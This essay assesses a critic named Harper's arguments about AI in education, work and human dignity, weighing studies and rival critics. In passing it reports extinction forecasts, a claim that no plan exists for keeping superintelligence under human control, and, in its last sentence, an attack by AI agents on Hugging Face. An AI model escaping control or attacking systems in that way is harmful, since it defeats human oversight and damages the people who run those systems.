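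A small MIT study from June 2025 has become the usual evidence for this kind of worry. The Harvard Gazette's *What will AI mean for humanity* describes how Nataliya Kos'myna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues had 54 students from the Boston area write essays on questions such as "Is there true happiness?" One group could use ChatGPT, another could search the internet, and the third had no help. Electrodes on the scalp showed much less brain activity in the ChatGPT group, whose essays resembled one another. A minute after handing in their work, 83 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote a line of it, compared with 11 percent of the others. If the groups were equal in size, that is 15 of 18 students in the ChatGPT group and 2 of 18 in each of the others, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

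The meaning of the gap is less clear. People don't remember sentences they didn't compose, and a brain doing less work will show less activity. Salon (2026) went further, warning that brains "start to atrophy" when people don't engage them, but the quotation test cannot show that. Whether relying on AI weakens the brain presumably depends on how often people do it and what other mental work they do.

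*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that measured learning more directly. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints but withheld the answers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI. These numbers may not carry over to college essays, but they fit Harper's fear that students perform better with AI while learning less.

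The result also supports his critics' case, because a change in design removed the damage. Demian Hommel, who teaches geography at Oregon State University, replied to Harper in Faculty Focus that an assignment a chatbot can wreck was already a bad assignment. A single paper due at 11:59 p.m., with no drafts or discussion, tempted students to pay a ghostwriter long before ChatGPT existed. Hommel would have students submit outlines, drafts and records of how they used AI, and then defend their claims aloud. He also objects that a ban on devices shuts out students who rely on screen readers, captions or speech-to-text software, and warns that graduates will enter professions where AI is already widespread.

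On that last point, Hommel attacks a position Harper doesn't hold. Harper wants students to learn to use AI in the labs, and writes that ignorance of it "represents neither wisdom nor virtue". The objection about disability is more serious, because human helpers cost far more than software, and a student who can read independently with a machine may not want to depend on a person.

Hommel's remedy has become harder to apply since he wrote. Current AI systems can produce the outline, three drafts and a plausible diary of the writing process along with the finished essay. Speaking in person is much harder to fake, but giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes a professor 50 hours. Hommel concedes that good assessment will require more teachers and smaller classes. Colleges that can afford them may not need Harper's ban, but others will find Hommel's advice hard to follow.

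According to the blog post, a college that adopted Harper's rules would lose 95 percent of its applicants and face lawsuits from students with disabilities. The 95 percent figure is a joke or a guess, and a few colleges might attract students by going offline. A more basic limit is that most American students don't live on a small residential campus, so even complete success would leave most of the problem unsolved.

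When the essay appeared, colleges were taking the opposite approach. Gecker (2025), in *ChatGPT bans evolve into ‘AI literacy’ as colleges scramble*, reported that take-home essays were becoming obsolete and that schools were replacing early bans with lessons in using AI. But *As AI use rises, some Georgetown classes are disconnecting from technology* (The Georgetown Voice, 2025) reported that some Georgetown professors had banned devices from their classes at the start of that fall.

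Restrictions have since spread furthest among younger students. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for nearly 600,000 students from prekindergarten through eighth grade, according to The EDU Ledger's *School districts and universities ban AI*. Los Angeles barred students from using such tools on district devices for the 2026–27 school year. Rogers (2026) argued in *Banning student AI use will let original thinking flourish again* that threats of punishment have had no effect on cheating at universities and that only a ban can save critical thinking there.

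The political scientist Yascha Mounk writes in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025) that students need to think both with AI and without it. Harper's labs and typewriters would provide for both, so his plan is less eccentric than its critics suggest. His real disagreement with Mounk and Hommel is about whether students can resist a chatbot that is always within reach. The Turkish experiment gives him some support, since students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer.

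### Work

Harper has published little about jobs. His June 2025 essay, *What happens when people don't understand how AI works*, mentions the vulnerable workers who screen traumatic material so that companies can train their models. That harm is already happening, and it would be a harm even if the models turned out to be useless. The Argument reported that he used the essay against forecasts of rapid change in employment, which is still the clearest sign of his view on whether AI will put people out of work.

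That use of the essay is hard to reconcile with counting labor-market upheaval among AI's pressing harms, since mere mimics couldn't replace many people. Some executives will probably fire workers because they believe the hype, whatever the software can do, as Harper could argue, but they would have to start hiring again once the work suffered. His essay about college raises a similar problem. In it, Harper assumes that a chatbot can write papers good enough to earn a student a degree, and employers pay graduates to do some of the same things.

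Research on employment doesn't settle whether Harper or his critics are right about work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to follow employment after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the paper's first version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to those in less exposed work. This figure measures a gap between groups, which can widen because one group loses jobs or because the other gains them. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, the exposed group would be 13 percent behind with about 96 workers, having lost only 4.

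Employers can widen such a gap without firing anybody, by not replacing juniors who leave. The people harmed are then those who never got an offer, who wouldn't appear in layoff figures. But AI may not be the only cause. Young people are usually the first to suffer when companies hire less for any reason, and interest rates were also rising sharply in late 2022. The researchers allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the gap. Companies may still have had other reasons to cut junior programmers in particular, such as having hired too many during the pandemic.

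In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official employment records. They found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or recorded hours in any of those occupations. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the results reflect much weaker models than today's.

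Taken together, the studies are better evidence of modest harm to young people in particular occupations than of a transformation of employment. Harper's skepticism about the short term looks reasonable so far, though for reasons that have little to do with his account of how language models work. Some of the people he argues against have also moved closer to his view. Cal Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cautions that findings from current data are necessarily weak signals about the future.

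Amodei's revised forecast would fit Harper's argument about practice better than mass unemployment would. A junior lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts still has a job, but she may never learn to draft one, and in ten years her firm will need someone who can tell when a draft is wrong. Companies that stop hiring juniors will face the same shortage sooner. Studies that count jobs and hires can't measure this loss, and Brookings points out that researchers have concentrated on employers' demand for labor and neglected many other ways AI might affect workers.

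## Where does he stand among AI's critics, safety advocates and boosters?

Harper explains most directly how he differs from other critics of AI in "There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI", which The Atlantic published on June 2, 2026. The word is "sin", which he finds embarrassing to use, a bit like throwing salt over his shoulder. But no other word seems strong enough to him for companies that sell robot companions to lonely old people, or for a billionaire who trains AI on humanity's stolen work and then plans to sell it back as a utility. The writers he thinks treat AI with enough moral seriousness are, or were, Christians, including Ivan Illich, the philosopher Charles Taylor, the Presbyterian theologian Carl Trueman and Pope Leo, who had recently issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

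Harper writes that secular critics mostly list harms: pollution, stolen intellectual property, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, surveillance, underpaid foreign labor and upheaval in the domestic job market. He calls these "arguably the most pressing issues presented by AI" and grants that governments can measure and regulate them. But he thinks that even if they were all fixed, AI would still unsettle people's ideas of dignity and meaning and threaten to take over the most interesting parts of life and work. To explain why that would be bad, a critic needs a positive account of what a human being is.

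Many critics rely only on what Leif Weatherby of New York University calls "remainder humanism", which defines the human as whatever machines cannot yet do. The problem is that this definition shrinks as machines improve. Someone who said in 2020 that proving great theorems and writing good novels set people apart would have had to reconsider by the end of 2026. Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions a French literary prize that dropped an acclaimed novel amid accusations that AI had written much of it.

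Christian humanists don't have to retreat in this way. If people have worth because God made them in his image, Harper writes, "what the robots can or cannot do is in some sense irrelevant". Harper, who describes himself as a not especially observant Presbyterian, doesn't ask readers to convert, only to accept that humans share some universal nature and that technology can encroach on it.

### Does human dignity need a religious basis?

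Harper makes a good case against remainder humanism, but the weakness of that view is not evidence for Christianity. An unbeliever can't decide that God made people in his image just because the belief would be useful against chatbots. Harper seems aware of this, since he says only that a secular humanism without equally deep reasoning "may not be adequate". So his argument depends on whether there are secular accounts of human nature that don't shrink as machines improve.

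Kant grounded dignity in the capacity to act on moral principles, so a machine with this capacity would share human dignity without reducing it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every person should be able to exercise, such as play, practical reasoning and living with others, and a machine that plays well would not remove any of them from her list. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* starts from experience instead. It treats what it is like to be a student, a believer or a lover as much the same in every culture, and describes how AI disturbs each of these experiences.

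Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, by a teacher of political philosophy, draws on a largely secular tradition to argue against AI. It borrows from John Stuart Mill, who asked what would become of a people if one man of superhuman intelligence managed all their affairs. Mill thought they would become passive, because people develop their minds and feelings by acting. He didn't assume that this ruler would govern badly, so the argument applies just as well to a very good machine. It is also close to Harper's argument about lost practice in dating and college. Yet the essay also includes the complaint that AI has undermined humans' status as "the distinctive bearers of language", which is remainder humanism again. Harper is right that secular critics fall into it easily, even when they have a better argument.

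His religious alternative also has a gap. If human worth comes from God and doesn't depend on ability, no chatbot can take it away, so it is unclear what AI threatens. Harper needs the further claim, which he finds in the encyclical, that people can keep their worth and still live less and less like human beings. But that is a claim about how people ought to live, the question Mill was trying to answer, and the doctrine that God made humans in his image doesn't settle it. Primeau (2026), in *Logos-Like Machines*, even makes a Christian case for AI, partly on the grounds that it will start a serious conversation about human nature and destiny.

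A positive account of humanity can also do harm, as Harper showed in his 2021 essay on eugenics. Once people agree on what a proper human life is, they can judge that others fall short of it. The writer in Compact says that humanity's purpose is "to produce and achieve", which is a poor fit for infants and people too disabled to work. An account that doesn't depend on ability is safer in this respect, and Harper quotes the pope's warning against burdening the vulnerable for the sake of "a supposed optimization of the species". But Christian belief did not reliably protect people from eugenics in the period Harper studies. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilization in 1930, while W. R. Inge, the dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London, was a prominent eugenicist. In 2026 Harper doesn't return to his earlier question of who gets to decide, though someone would have to decide which technologies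 encroach on human nature.

In *AI Is Not the Sin. It Is What Sin Optimizes Through* (2026), a blogger who replied to Harper on the day his essay appeared accepts the word "sin" but blames capital rather than AI. Capital, the blogger argues, uses AI to sell artificial girlfriends and would sell something else without it. This is partly unfair, because Harper's examples are already about companies and a billionaire. But the two do disagree about Harper's thought experiment, in which nobody uses AI for "naked profit". Harper thinks AI would still be a threat. The blogger thinks it could then do a lot of good, for example by preserving endangered languages or helping disabled people, provided that it didn't flatten everything into a polished average. To answer this, Harper would have to show what harm such uses do, which he doesn't attempt in the June essay.

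### Moral conviction and practical reasons

Harper imagines that every measurable harm has gone away, which is close to a test that psychologists use for moral conviction. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Outright opponents were a minority, from 6 to 44 percent. Most of them showed "consequence insensitivity", meaning that they would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small. They also tended to think that using AI a little was as wrong as using it a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere.

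The researchers contacted some participants again, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a task in which AI would have helped. People used AI 42 percent less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization. Their moral conviction thus predicted their behavior, but this doesn't prove that it caused their reluctance, since people who dislike computers might both moralize AI and avoid it.

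Opponents who moralized AI usually defended their view in practical language. This fits Harper's complaint about secular critics well. Someone who feels that something is deeply wrong with an AI girlfriend, but has no word like "sin" for it, may talk about data centers' water use instead. A less flattering explanation is that people have the feeling first and find reasons for it afterward, in which case Harper's theology could be one more such reason. Neither explanation shows that the feeling is mistaken. Most people would condemn torture for entertainment however large the audience, so they too would count as insensitive to consequences. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that this kind of opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI.

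The study also found that one general attitude toward AI explained people's answers better than separate judgments of each use did, which is more awkward for moral critics. A digital girlfriend and a program that searches case law have little in common, and someone who condemns both equally is probably not thinking hard about either. Harper is more selective in practice, since he wants colleges to teach students to use AI in supervised labs.

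### The three camps

Among the AI-ethics critics, Emily Bender is probably closest to him. Both call AI a con and object to how companies hide the people behind it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the effort in building a machine-learning product is work on data, much of it badly paid. The unsigned notes to *Empire of AI with Karen Hao*, an episode of Harper's podcast Time To Say Goodbye, praise Hao for exposing the same kind of exploitation. Bender also traces the pursuit of human-level AI back to eugenics, as Harper did with existential-risk research. But she relies on work co-written by the philosopher Torres, and Harper had rejected Torres's charge against Nick Bostrom as hyperbolic.

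Harper would say that Bender's concerns, however justified, leave out the deeper problem. That is truer of some other secular critics than of Bender. She objects that the builders of image datasets dehumanized their workers by treating them as interchangeable units of intelligence, and that companies describe people's minds as if they were computers. She also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that computers could make judicial decisions but "ought not be given such tasks". None of these objections depends on a utilitarian count of harms. But Weizenbaum's reason was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so even he left open the possibility that a better machine could be given such tasks. Bender and Harper still disagree about where the wrong lies. For Bender, it lies in what powerful people do to others with the help of a misleading label, and a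 world that stopped them would have little left to fear from AI. Harper thinks that world would still have reason to fear it.

Nate Soares is among the least compromising AI-safety advocates. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy interviewed him in March 2026 as someone who was still talking about an AI apocalypse. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Harper agrees with him that governments should cooperate on AI and that private companies shouldn't settle the matter themselves. But Harper distrusts confident forecasts of doom, and the book's title is a very confident one. Still, like the signatories of the 2023 statement, Soares is not a fatalist, because his prediction depends on someone building superintelligence.

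Other safety advocates are less certain. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method exists for finding such odds, and some people who quote them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. This supports Harper's distrust of the numbers, although a risk that nobody can measure may still be large. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Because that statement is about the present, skepticism about forecasts gives no special reason to doubt it.

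Harper is furthest from the boosters, although he allowed in 2025 that AI might transform the world for the better. In the June essay, he mainly criticizes the hope that people will create a digital successor species. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic statement of this hope in 1988, when he described future robots as humanity's "mind children". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) places Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the start of a techno-utopian dream in which technology frees the mind from the body. Harper and Moravec do agree that AI raises the question of what humans are for, a question that someone who sees AI only as a productivity tool would miss.

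Their disagreement shows why Harper cares so much about remainder humanism. If intelligence is what makes humans valuable, then a more intelligent successor would be more valuable, and regret at being replaced would be mere sentiment. Harper rejects that premise, but a critic who also rests human worth on ability has accepted it and can only hope that machines remain less capable. Harper is less convincing when he attributes the view he attacks to "many of Silicon Valley's leaders", because he names none of them and most boosters promise cures and abundance for humans. Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, also thinks that some builders want to create a god, and she too turns to Pope Leo for an alternative.

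### Do present harms and catastrophe compete for attention?

AI-ethics critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from damage AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers.

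The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. One result in the second experiment favored the critics, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

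The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least right afterward. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose which dangers to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

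Some safety advocates do put preventing catastrophe first. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that all other efforts are meaningless if humanity dies out. That is true, but it doesn't mean the other efforts should wait. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, work on schools or loneliness still has a 90 percent chance of mattering. Concern about present harms may even help the advocates. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those stressing jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work, but the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

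Harper's June essay doesn't mention extinction or propose any policy. He doesn't need the distraction argument, since he already wants governments to take existential risk seriously. Some policies would also serve both aims. The writer in Compact wants to limit chatbots that imitate human personalities and to end the pursuit of superintelligence, a program that Harper and Soares could each support for their own reasons.

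### How his position changed

Harper doesn't say that his views developed from one essay to the next, so any account of how they changed is an interpretation. In 2021 he was writing about the politics of extinction fear, with AI as a minor example. Around that time he also wrote an opinion piece for The Daily Beast on Elon Musk's belief that he is saving the world. In January 2024 Harper treated the fear of AI as the latest extinction panic. By June 2025 he was describing AI as a con, and a year later as a threat to human nature, regardless of what the machines can do.

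The last step matters most for the strength of his case, because Harper's 2025 essay depended on a claim about what language models are, and their progress has weakened that claim. The 2026 argument makes no such claim, so it wasn't weakened when an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. But Harper hasn't withdrawn the earlier view, and in the June essay he still calls what ChatGPT produces a "facsimile". The change was also more gradual than the dates suggest. He was already using Illich's ideas in May 2024, and in 2026 he wrote that the word "sin" had troubled him for the past few years.

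His attitude toward people who claim to know what humanity is for has changed more sharply. He was suspicious of them in 2021, because the eugenicists had been so sure, but in 2026 he thinks nobody can resist AI properly without making such a claim. The two positions are compatible if the account of humanity's purpose he wants gives every person the same worth, as the Christian one is supposed to, but he has not yet explained this himself. He seems to have published nothing on AI since June, so it is unclear whether the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July has changed his view of the safety advocates.
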